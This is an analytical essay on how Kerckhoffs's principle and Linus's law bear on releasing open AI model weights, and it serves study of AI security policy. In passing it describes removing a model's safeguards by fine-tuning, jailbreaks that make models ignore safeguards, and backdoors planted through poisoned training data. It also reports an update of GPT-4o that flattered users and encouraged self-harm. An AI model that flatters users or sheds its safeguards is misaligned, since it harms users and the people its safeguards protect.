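# Kerckhoffs's principle and Linus's law in the debate over open model weights

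## What the two principles say about ciphers and software

Kerckhoffs's principle and Linus's law are maxims from computer security that people now cite in the debate over whether AI developers should publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Linus's law is the programmer Eric Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that a fault that baffles one programmer will look obvious to somebody in a large enough crowd. Supporters of publication argue that secrecy is a poor basis for safety and that outside inspectors will find faults the developer missed. Opponents answer that nobody can repair every copy of a model once its weights are in circulation. Neither Kerckhoffs nor Raymond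 had such models in mind, and both maxims carry conditions in their own field that people who quote them often leave out.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published a long article on ciphers, *La cryptographie militaire*, in a French military journal. Armies had by then begun to send their orders by telegraph. The article set six requirements for a cipher that many commanders would share for an unlimited time. The cipher had to be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. The system could not depend on being kept secret, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm, and this requirement is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. The key had to be easy to remember without notes and easy to change. The cipher also had to suit the telegraph, be portable, and be simple to use.

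Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the material part of a system: tables, code dictionaries and machines. The French army then relied on a code dictionary, and he objected that a secret shared by so many people was at risk in every engagement. The key is much smaller, just a word or number that selects one of many ways to scramble the message. An officer can memorize it. If the enemy learns it, the correspondents agree on another, whereas the loss of a code dictionary means printing a new one and getting it to everybody. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws the general lesson that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that readers often forget about replacement. Kerckhoffs did not think that replacing keys made up for a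 weak cipher, though. He warned that commanders in a long campaign could not count on being able to change keys at will.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the idea an exact form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, … Tₘ. Each key *i* selects one transformation, which turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each key, and lacks only the chosen key *i*. He called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since a designer has to expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

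Real codebreakers often do not know which cipher they face, and Shannon counted that uncertainty as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message, and each type has the same number of keys, the enemy has three times as many possibilities to try. The designer could get a larger increase by adding two binary digits to the key, and could change those digits after a leak. A large number of keys does not guarantee security either. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet Shannon estimated that some thirty letters of intercepted English are enough to determine the solution.

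Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule about what designers should assume, and it does not require anyone to publish a design. An army can follow it while keeping a sound cipher secret, provided the cipher would remain secure if captured. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), a paper on what AI researchers can learn from computer security, concedes that hiding a well-built system may make an attacker's work harder. It criticises security through obscurity in the strict sense, where the attacker's ignorance is the main protection. Kerckhoffs went further in his advice to the War Ministry. He wanted it to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries were free to copy, partly because officers who had studied codebreaking would make fewer of the blunders that give keys away. This argument for openness as a means of learning needs separate evidence.

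### Linus's law

Raymond named his law after Linus Torvalds, who began the Linux operating system and in its early days sometimes released more than one new version of its core, the kernel, in a day. Raymond states the law formally in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), where he writes that with enough testers and co-developers "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". He argues that each tester approaches the program from a different angle and with different tools, so a larger crowd is more likely to include someone whose methods suit the bug. Contributors also select themselves, since those who send in corrections have used the software, learned how it works and produced something that looks like a fix.

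Torvalds objected to Raymond's first wording, which treated finding a problem and understanding it as one step. He said that the person who understands a problem is often not the one who found it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge". For security, the fix must also be delivered, because a correction on the developer's machine protects nobody else. The law therefore depends on someone noticing the flaw in the code, someone understanding it well enough to write a fix, and the fix reaching users, normally as a patch, which removes a known flaw from copies already in use. The process often fails at delivery. The security engineer Ross Anderson observed in the early 2000s that most attacks over networks exploited flaws for which a patch already existed. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, a paper by Anderson, also cites a study of IBM mainframes in which the company fixed a bug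 the eighth time customers reported it.

### When openness helps the defender

Programmers say "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, tried to work out when each saying is right. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) finds three assumptions behind the programmers' slogan: disclosure gives attackers little or no help, it leads to better defences, and it spreads those defences to others who need them. He then distinguishes four cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

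| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

Whether secrecy helps often depends on whether an attacker can try again. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it is of little use once the trespasser's friends know where it is. Hidden traps in packaged software soon lose their value in the same way, because anyone can buy a copy, attack it at home as many times as they like and post the results. The maker also cannot tell millions of users how to close a hole without attackers finding out. A military base is different, because an attack on it risks heavy losses and the defenders can quietly make improvements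 through their chain of command.

Anderson modeled the same problem mathematically and got a more even result, in which openness helps attackers and defenders equally. In the model, bug *i* has a probability e^(−Eᵢt) of surviving *t* random tests. For a large system with many bugs, the failure rate after long testing is roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Closing the source makes every bug λ times harder to find. The defenders' testing is then equivalent to only t/λ tests, which raises the failure rate to λK/t. But the attacker's search also slows by a factor of λ, so the rate at which attackers succeed returns to K/t. Anderson accepted that openness could still matter, because the result holds only if bugs are numerous and independent, people find them at random, and developers fix them as soon as they are found. Any real advantage has to come from a departure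 from those conditions.

One such departure is timing. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws whose full details were published at once with flaws whose details were not. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more of the possible targets, although their total volume did not change. That fits badly with the assumption that disclosure gives attackers little help, at least before a patch is in place.

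Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, accept a short-term disadvantage of this kind and still favour openness. They note that a system's design and its implementation were nearly the same thing in Kerckhoffs's day, whereas today a sound design can be implemented in millions of lines of faulty code. They argue that the principle nonetheless extends to source code. Publishing source adds no new flaws, but it makes existing ones easier to see, which at first raises the likelihood of a successful attack. Later that likelihood should fall, because users can find and patch flaws without waiting for the vendor. They limit the argument to general-purpose computers, noting that different considerations may apply to embedded devices, whose software is hard to patch.

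### The evidence on many eyes

Raymond offered Linux as evidence for the law, but some software engineers thought this was not enough. Robert Glass listed the law as a fallacy in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003). He argued that nobody had shown it to be true and that, in research on code inspection, returns fell quickly after the first two to four reviewers. Petersen notes in *Book Reviews Section* that Glass claimed only that the law lacked support, not that open source was worse than the alternatives.

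Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams then looked for support in the records of real projects. In *Secure open source collaboration* (2009), they compared the known vulnerabilities in a Red Hat version of the Linux kernel with logs of who had changed which files, to see whether, past some point, having more developers makes code less secure. *Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law and software security* (2010) extended the work to the PHP programming language and the network tool Wireshark. It reports that in all three projects, files changed by six or more developers were at least four times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files changed by fewer.

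Raymond's "eyeballs" include people who read and test code as well as those who change it. *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Tejeda, Spates and colleagues, 2014) came closer to measuring this wider group by examining 159,254 code reviews from Google's Chromium browser project and 667 vulnerabilities that reviewers had missed. It found that files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers had earlier taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

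These correlations do not refute the law. Risky files probably attract more reviewers. The data also include only flaws that someone has found, so a file that nobody examines will look clean. Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson (2020), in *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric*, found that Google's most popular open-source projects had a 27% higher rate of bug fixes than its less popular ones, and took this as a sign that more users find more bugs. The Chromium result seems the most useful of these because it suggests that reviewers' experience matters more for security than their number.

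Critics of Linus's law usually cite Heartbleed, a bug that researchers disclosed in April 2014 in OpenSSL, the open-source library that encrypted much of the web's traffic. The code lacked a length check, so an attacker could ask a server to echo a short message, claim that the message was far longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next in memory, including private keys. The faulty code had been public for two years. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation later said of that year's big open-source flaws that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". Once somebody had looked, the rest of the process worked. Developers quickly issued a patch, and server operators could install it and replace their keys.

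The xz backdoor of 2024 is harder to interpret. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the person who maintained xz Utils, a compression tool in most Linux systems, and then planted code that would have given its author a way into many servers. The code was hidden in what looked like test files, and a script that activated it was in the release packages but not in the public repository. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took half a second too long, and he traced the delay to the backdoor before the major stable versions of Linux had adopted the release. Freund was a curious outsider who found the problem, as Raymond said outsiders would, but the attacker had also got in as a helpful outsider. Hoepman and Jacobs describe a 2003 attempt to slip a backdoor into the Linux kernel, which its developers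 caught, and blame the danger on loosely run projects more than on published source.

### AI tools as extra eyes

Expert attention was scarce until recently, but by 2026 AI models could supply a great deal of it. Anthropic had used its Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a long history of security review, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that more than five million automated test runs had missed. An April 2026 post on the site Open Source Security concludes that if AI tools find vulnerabilities wherever people point them, hardly anyone can have been looking before. That goes a little far, since people may have looked and failed to find the flaws, but in either case the flaws stayed in open code for years.

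Vulnerabilities have since been found faster than they have been fixed. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) put the year's count above 100,000 by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them, a share that has hardly changed. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, or about 6%, according to figures reproduced by Openwall (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck, in a later critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of findings, counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so a little over 4% were marked fixed.

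Not all of those 4,866 are unfixed flaws, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some findings are wrong. Some of the reports were also recent. Anthropic has listed 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94%. It sent a further 3,225 straight to maintainers with a warning that they might include false positives. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company lowered its totals in November after finding that many reports duplicated one another. VulnCheck doubts the high confirmation rate, noting that the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. It also cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, where one of five reported findings was a real vulnerability.

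Even if we discount the evidence heavily, the scarce resource is now the time of people who can judge a report, write a fix and get it to users. Torvalds thought finding a flaw was the bigger challenge, but that no longer seems right for well-known open-source software in 2026. Anderson's model also fits developers less well now, because it assumed that every flaw found would be fixed.

### Terms used for AI models

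Model weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts until a model performs well. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, though nobody can read them line by line like source code. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters on input and output, or account bans.

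The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In a staged release, a developer publishes smaller or weaker versions of a model first and stronger ones later, while watching for misuse, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019.

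## The argument that openness makes AI safer, and what Kerckhoffs's principle adds to it

Supporters of open weights usually make their security argument in a sentence or two and leave some of its steps unstated. In full, it needs four premises:

1. Safety that depends on secrecy is unreliable.
2. Public inspection finds more flaws than private inspection.
3. Fixes for those flaws reach the people at risk.
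4. Secrecy would not keep the capability from attackers for long.

The conclusion is that releasing a model's weights makes AI safer than withholding them. Kerckhoffs's principle bears on premise 1 and Linus's law on premise 2. Premises 2 and 3 describe the benefit of release, and premise 4 limits the added risk, which is small if attackers will soon have an equally capable model anyway. Premises 2 to 4 correspond closely to the three assumptions that Swire found behind the programmers' slogan about obscurity. Premise 1 does not establish the conclusion by itself, since an unreliable protection may still be better than none. Premise 1 is examined first, premises 2 and 3 in the next section, and premise 4 in the section after that.

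### What supporters of open weights have said

One of the earliest defences of release rested on public awareness rather than on finding bugs. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it for spam and fake news. Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, called this a mistake. Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as chemical weapons, and deceptive ones, such as faked images. He argued that society has to restrict the destructive kind, but that the deceptive kind mostly stops working once people in general know about it. Stalin could erase enemies from photographs because few people then knew that photographs could be altered. Thirty years of Photoshop have since made viewers more sceptical.

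Zhang relied on something like the last of the four premises, expecting other researchers to replicate any discovery within years or even months. Zhang also thought that none of OpenAI's sample texts were good enough for direct misuse, and would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date. The argument from awareness addresses fewer of people's worries about current models. Knowing that a model can write malicious code does not protect a server from that code, and Zhang thought society should restrict some knowledge, such as instructions for making antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

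The analogy with software is much plainer in Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The 2023 statement, which has 1,821 signatures, says that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". Some signatories, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Brian Behlendorf of the Linux Foundation, knew the security maxims from their own work. Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models, also signed. The text is more cautious than its slogan that openness is "an antidote, not a poison". It rejects the idea that proprietary control is the only way to avoid large-scale harm, but acknowledges that malicious people can abuse open models. Its signatories disagree about how to manage and release open models, so someone could sign it and still oppose the release of a particular one.

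In July 2025, the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Yann LeCun, another signatory and then Meta's chief AI scientist, whether there was any empirical evidence that open AI leads to more safety. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun first cited the history of software, where open platforms have "more eyeballs" on them and "bugs are fixed faster". He then said that many academic studies of AI safety had been possible only because researchers could run and modify open models themselves. The second answer is better because it is about AI, but it concerns research on models and doesn't establish whether users benefit. On premise 4, LeCun said that if the West closed its research, the ideas would "seep anyway" to rivals, with a delay. Much of the disagreement over premise 4 is about how valuable such a delay would be.

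LeCun supported openness mainly to keep a few companies' assistants from controlling everything people read, which he saw as the bigger danger. After leaving Meta, he made the same case in a speech at the UN's Open Source Week, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. The speech includes security, along with price, in a short list of reasons why the market prefers open platforms. LeCun compared limits on access to fifteenth-century controls on printing, called them "medieval obscurantism", and said that the dangers of misuse were "very widely overstated". Anyone who accepts that last claim hardly needs the four premises, because secrecy would have little danger to prevent.

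In a 2024 manifesto published with a new set of Llama models, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, treated accidents and deliberate misuse separately, as TIME reported. Later statements often blur this distinction. He argued that open systems should suffer fewer accidents because more people can examine them, and that "historically, open-source software has been more secure for this reason". For deliberate misuse, he argued that governments and large companies with more computing power would use their own models to keep less sophisticated attackers in check. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI replied that an attacker has to be lucky only once, while a defender has to be lucky every time. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute objected that some of the large actors are authoritarian states. Zuckerberg therefore presented public inspection as a way to reduce accidents,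 whereas Kerckhoffs wrote about a deliberate enemy.

Zuckerberg had also said in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make release unsafe. A year later he emphasized this reservation more. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, Nolan (2025) reported that he expected "novel safety concerns" from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every domain. Meta then mixed open and closed releases until August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough for a laptop. It also said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) suggests that the company may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals'. Zuckerberg's accompanying essay, *The Future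 is for Everyone*, calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety. This continues his 2024 argument about large actors, and it does not depend on anyone finding flaws in the weights.

By then much of the industry had endorsed the security argument. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. The longer list on its copy of the letter includes OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed, but not Anthropic. Most of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own systems, and only two of its ten paragraphs deal with safety. In those two, the signatories argue that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity" and that many teams can find and fix vulnerabilities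 in open models. They also admit that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they do not explain how one team's fix would reach those versions.

The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), published three days later, strengthens the letter's "can be" to "has repeatedly proven". But the foundation adds that "openness alone does not guarantee trust" and that AI also needs testing, safeguards and human oversight.

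Hugging Face also signed the July letter, but it had been more cautious in 2019. That May it released a conversational program based on GPT-2 but, according to an OpenAI timeline, decided not to release the large GPT-2 model. Lawfare noted that the company limited its release of a chatbot, described how people could misuse it, and suggested ways to identify other people's misleading chatbots.

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (April 2026) is mostly about open code and open tools, so it reverses that decision less directly than one might expect. It describes software security as a race through four stages: detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and distributing the patch. In an open project, a whole community can work on each stage, while in a closed one every stage depends on a single vendor. The post discusses open models mainly as tools for defenders,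 who need abilities comparable to those of attackers. The July letter makes the same point, and the Linux Foundation supports it with the example of a break-in at Hugging Face that defenders analysed with open models. This argument is separate from the one about many inspectors, because a hospital that uses an open model to scan its own software benefits even if nobody has ever found a flaw in the weights.

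### How unreliable secrecy is

AI is making some secrets easier to uncover. Companies often sell software as machine code and keep the readable source code private. Hugging Face points out that AI tools increasingly help people work backwards from the machine code, which exposes a lot of old software in embedded devices that nobody maintains anymore.

Similar evidence comes from hardware. Rowhammer is an attack in which a program accesses rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Manufacturers keep some details of their defences secret. In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues tested AI agents against seven such defences, under conditions ranging from full knowledge of the design to none, and concluded that agents are eroding the benefit of secrecy. All seven defences were underprovisioned, so the result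 shows how badly secrecy protects a weak defence but is less informative about whether secrecy adds anything to a strong one.

Secrecy can still hinder an attacker. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied attackers who alter an input slightly so that a model misreads it. Such attackers often cannot examine the target, so they practise on a substitute, and both sides choose between a model with special defences and one without. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers did better when their substitute matched the defender's choice, so a defender could gain by hiding it. But with only two options, the secret is at most one bit of information by Shannon's measure, and an attacker with enough resources will prepare for both.

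In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Peter Hall, Olivia Mundahl and Sunoo Park favour more transparency in AI. They observe that regulators, researchers and users are calling for it, while the companies that build AI are comparatively absent from those calls. They object to obscurity only when it is the main protection, and the transparency they favour does not "prescribe disclosure of every last detail", so their position falls well short of a general case for releasing weights.

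Hall and colleagues also discuss how AI differs from older systems that have to be secure, and misuse is probably the difference that matters most here. A model's safeguards often have to protect other people from the user, whereas a cipher protects its users from outsiders. The user of an open-weight model also owns the machine it runs on. To apply Kerckhoffs's principle to a model, one must first decide which part counts as the system that the enemy may know and which part counts as the key. There are at least three ways to do this, and they lead to different advice about release.

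### If the weights are the key

A model can be written as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y the output, f the architecture and θ the weights. This looks like Shannon's account of a cipher, with θ in place of the key. A developer could publish f and keep θ secret. On this reading, a closed model complies with Kerckhoffs's principle, which allows the key to be secret, and people who cite the principle as a reason to publish weights misapply it.

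Weights make a poor key, though. They are large files, and a developer has to keep working copies on the machines that serve its customers. Replacing them means training another model, which is expensive. Changing a stolen key keeps the thief from reading later messages, but training a new model does not stop the thief from using the old one as before.

The comparison also fails because many different sets of weights can give a model much the same abilities, whereas normally only the right key will decipher a message. An attacker does not need one developer's weights if another developer has trained a different set that works as well. A closed model can even help with that training through distillation, the practice of using one model's outputs to train another. The July letter defends distillation as a widely used technique, and Meta used it to make Muse Glimmer from its own larger model.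 How long keeping weights secret puts an ability out of reach therefore depends on the capability lag, which cannot be determined from Kerckhoffs's article.

Zuckerberg's 2024 case for open models rested partly on the risk of theft. His manifesto, as quoted by TIME, said that most technology companies' security is far from the level that would stop China from stealing weights. He argued that if models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would therefore have the best ones, while universities and small businesses went without. Miotti answered that Zuckerberg's solution was "to just give it to them for free". Zuckerberg is right that secrecy should not be the only protection against a state capable of breaking it. But secrecy can still stop most criminals, who don't have a state's spies, and a copy stolen by one government reaches fewer people than a public download.

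Under this reading, a developer may withhold its weights, but it has to guard them like a key that it can never change. It should also know in advance what harm would follow if someone stole them.

### If the safeguards are the system

If we instead treat the safeguards as the system, Kerckhoffs's principle is hard to satisfy, because the safeguards have to hold against someone who has the weights, knows how the developer trained them and can change them.

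Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure even when the enemy has everything except the key. Current open-weight models mostly fail this test, because in an ordinary open-weight release the developer keeps nothing back that could serve as a key. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that a developer cannot enforce an output filter on a copy that runs on somebody else's computer. Users can also cheaply remove the refusals that training put into the weights.

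Some researchers are trying to give open-weight models a key. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a model whose weights are public but whose private abilities work only with a separate secret key. In one experiment, the keyed version had memorised 400 invented biographies. An attacker with all the parameters but not the key fine-tuned the public version on half of them to try to extract the other 200. The fine-tuned model did no better on those 200 than models that had never encountered them. In an earlier design, the password-locked model, a modest fraction of the private data had been enough to get past the lock. Knowing part of the key did not help the attacker either. The attacker could tell from the sizes of the weights which ones belonged to the locked part, but could not work out the arrangement that the key specifies.

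This is much closer to what Kerckhoffs had in mind than a trained refusal is, since it assumes that the enemy holds everything but a small secret. It is less clear whether it would work for dangerous abilities. Skill at breaking into computers overlaps with ordinary programming, so it may be harder to lock away than a biography, which is a set of separate facts. A leaked key would presumably also open every copy already downloaded, and the developer could not change the key in those copies.

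*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, likewise calls on developers to build safeguards into the model that still work after it has been widely distributed and modified, and describes the available methods as early-stage. Until such methods work, this reading of Kerckhoffs's principle implies that developers should judge an open-weight release as if the safeguards were already gone. The failure of safeguards is no reason to withhold a model that would do little harm without them. But the principle counts against releasing a model that would do serious harm, although supporters of open weights usually invoke it in favor of release.

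### If the service's filters are the system

Closed developers have to meet the same standard for the parts they control. Their service can filter each request and answer and block either one. If these filters count as part of the system under Kerckhoffs's principle, the developer should assume that attackers know how they work. *Beyond the Binary* notes that even heavily protected closed models remain susceptible to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. To this extent, the July letter's warning that closed models are not inherently safe is justified.

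Some secrecy about filters is still more defensible than secrecy about the design of packaged software. Swire argued that a hidden trap loses its value once attackers can test it as often as they like and share what they learn. Users of a closed service can share jailbreaks too, but they have to try them where the developer can watch. The developer can close their accounts and change a filter without announcing it. Because the developer can replace a filter's exact settings after a leak, they are a better secret than the weights. Secret settings should add to a filter that already works against people who understand it.

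A closed developer can test whether its filters still work when their design is known. It can give outside experts a full description of the filters and access to the service, then ask them to get past the filters. The developer would not have to release the weights.

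## Whether outsiders can find and fix flaws in released weights

Premises 2 and 3 hold that public inspection finds more flaws than private inspection and that fixes reach the people at risk. Both come from experience with open-source software, which an ordinary open-weight release resembles only in part. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, compared open-weight models to proprietary desktop software such as Microsoft Word. It reserved the comparison with Linux and the Firefox browser for models whose training data and code are also public. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), dropped the software comparisons. Word is an imperfect match, since Microsoft can send its customers security updates and they cannot easily alter the program, but in both cases people can run the product without seeing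 how its maker produced it.

### How models differ from source code

Zingg and colleagues ask whether the security benefits of open-source software carry over even to fully transparent models, which have public weights, data and training code. They identify four differences: models are hard to reproduce, interpret and patch, and their flaws can harm people who do not use them. Developers usually disclose less in an open-weight release, so these difficulties apply to it at least as strongly.

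Anyone can check whether a program comes from its published source by rebuilding it and comparing the two copies bit by bit. Such a check might have exposed the xz backdoor. Nobody can do the same for a large model, because retraining costs too much for almost everyone and two runs with the same code and data are very unlikely to produce the same weights. Researchers have made training verifiable for models with about a billion weights, but not yet for the largest ones. A developer could instead train inside secure hardware that signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights, although users would have to trust the chip's maker.

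Programmers write source code for other people to read, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour to its weights as a programmer can trace a program's behaviour to its code. A few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and the training data of a leading model is too large to inspect in the depth needed to find them. Outsiders can probe the weights with specialised tools, but this takes more expertise than reviewing ordinary code, so fewer people can do it. That is a problem for premise 2 if, as the Chromium study suggested, reviewers' experience matters more than their number.

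Flaws in released weights are even harder to fix than to find. Most software patches change a few lines of code and reach users through app stores or automatic updaters. A developer can retrain a model slightly to suppress a flaw, but Zingg and colleagues report that such repairs are unreliable and sometimes only hide the flaw better. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model from scratch. Developers also have no established way to send a repair to copies that run offline, and the repair may not work on copies that users have customised.

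Outsiders also have trouble contributing repairs. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) point out in *Open-Access AI* that open-source projects accept pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers can merge into the main version. Intel and AMD, for example, regularly contribute the code that lets Linux run well on their chips. Without a model's training data, however, nobody can say with confidence what else a proposed change to its weights would do. Nobel and his co-authors give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve", perhaps because its training text included a lot of formal Nigerian English. Outsiders can notice the habit but only guess at the cause, and they may have to ask the developer to deal with it, as customers of a closed model would.

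This objection may be a little too pessimistic, since outsiders do publish fine-tuned versions of open models. But those versions are separate copies, and their makers have to repeat the work whenever the developer releases a new model. Publishing the training data would answer part of the objection, though few outsiders could afford to retrain the model.

Model flaws also differ from software bugs in whom they harm. A software bug normally harms the people who run the software or their customers, which gives them a reason to install the patch. A flaw in a model may harm someone who has never used it. How well Linus's law works therefore depends on whether the flaw is in the code around the model, harms the model's user, or helps that user harm others.

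### Flaws in the surrounding code

A model needs ordinary software to load it, supply it with data and deliver its answers. Linus's law applies to this software with the same weaknesses as for any other. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found malicious code in the loading scripts of some models on Hugging Face. Reviewers can read such a script, flag it and publish a corrected version, which users have every reason to install. Public training code also lets reviewers look for subtler tampering, such as manipulation of the order in which data reaches the model.

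However, these benefits come from publishing code, and an open-weight release may include only some of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Meta's Llama models came with the code for running them but not the code for training them. A developer could also publish code while keeping the weights private.

### Flaws that harm the model's own user

A model may be biased, give its user dangerous advice, or obey instructions hidden in a web page, such as an order to buy the more expensive of two products. A large and varied group of testers is useful for finding such flaws. The people at risk want the fix, but delivering it to them is the main difficulty.

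*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. The GPT-4o case supports the claim that outsiders can find flaws, because they caught something OpenAI had missed, but they did so without having the weights.

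Central control also has a drawback for users. A closed developer can change a model without telling anyone, so a bank that has tested one version cannot be sure it is still using that version. With open weights, the bank can keep using the copy it tested.

The Chinese company Z.AI, which develops open-weight models, helped to write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Tse, Galeev and colleagues acknowledge that an update works only if downstream developers adopt it. Until they do, every product built on the model inherits the flaw, and many may fail in the same way. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, so a company could undo a repair soon after installing it. Tse and colleagues add that the benefit of outside scrutiny is "not automatic", because somebody needs the skill and coordination to act on the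 findings.

Linus's law therefore partly holds for this kind of flaw. The *International AI Safety Report* predicted that scrutiny of open models would help correct flaws "in future releases", and that seems about right. Inspecting a model today may help users of its successor more than its current users.

### Misuse against other people

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards. A person who wants to misuse the model has no reason to install a fix, and the victims can't install it themselves because they don't have a copy of the model.

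Suppose that a million computers run a program with a security bug, and that attackers choose targets at random. If 90% of the owners install the patch, the number of exposed computers falls by 90%, to 100,000. Now suppose that a million people have downloaded a model that can help with a certain crime, and that 100 of them intend to commit it. The developer publishes a version that reliably refuses to help, and 90% of users install it, but the 100 keep the old one. All 100 can still use the model for the crime, and they could even if every other user installed the fix.

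Both figures are simplified. Real attackers look for unpatched computers, so 90% uptake may reduce successful attacks by less than 90%. For models, a developer can ask hosting sites to take down the old version, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. Determined ones can find another copy. The previous edition noted that Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the most capable open-weight models, fits on a USB stick.

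For this kind of flaw, more inspectors may help the attacker. Anderson's finding that openness favours neither side depends on developers fixing the bugs they find. If nobody can fix them, testing no longer lowers the failure rate, which stays at some constant *r*. Attackers then succeed at rate *r* when the system is open and at *r*/λ when it is closed, so secrecy slows them without hurting the defenders. Zingg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They argue that finding flaws in a model now depends mainly on how much computing power someone will use, and that an attacker who will profit from a flaw may have more reason to use it. Attacks developed on open weights sometimes work on closed models too.

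### Why other fields are more cautious about disclosure

AI researchers were borrowing ideas from computer security as early as the dispute over GPT-2. OpenAI described its staged release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students at Brown University who replicated the model, used the same comparison to object that OpenAI was waiting several months, when the delay for a software flaw is often about one month.

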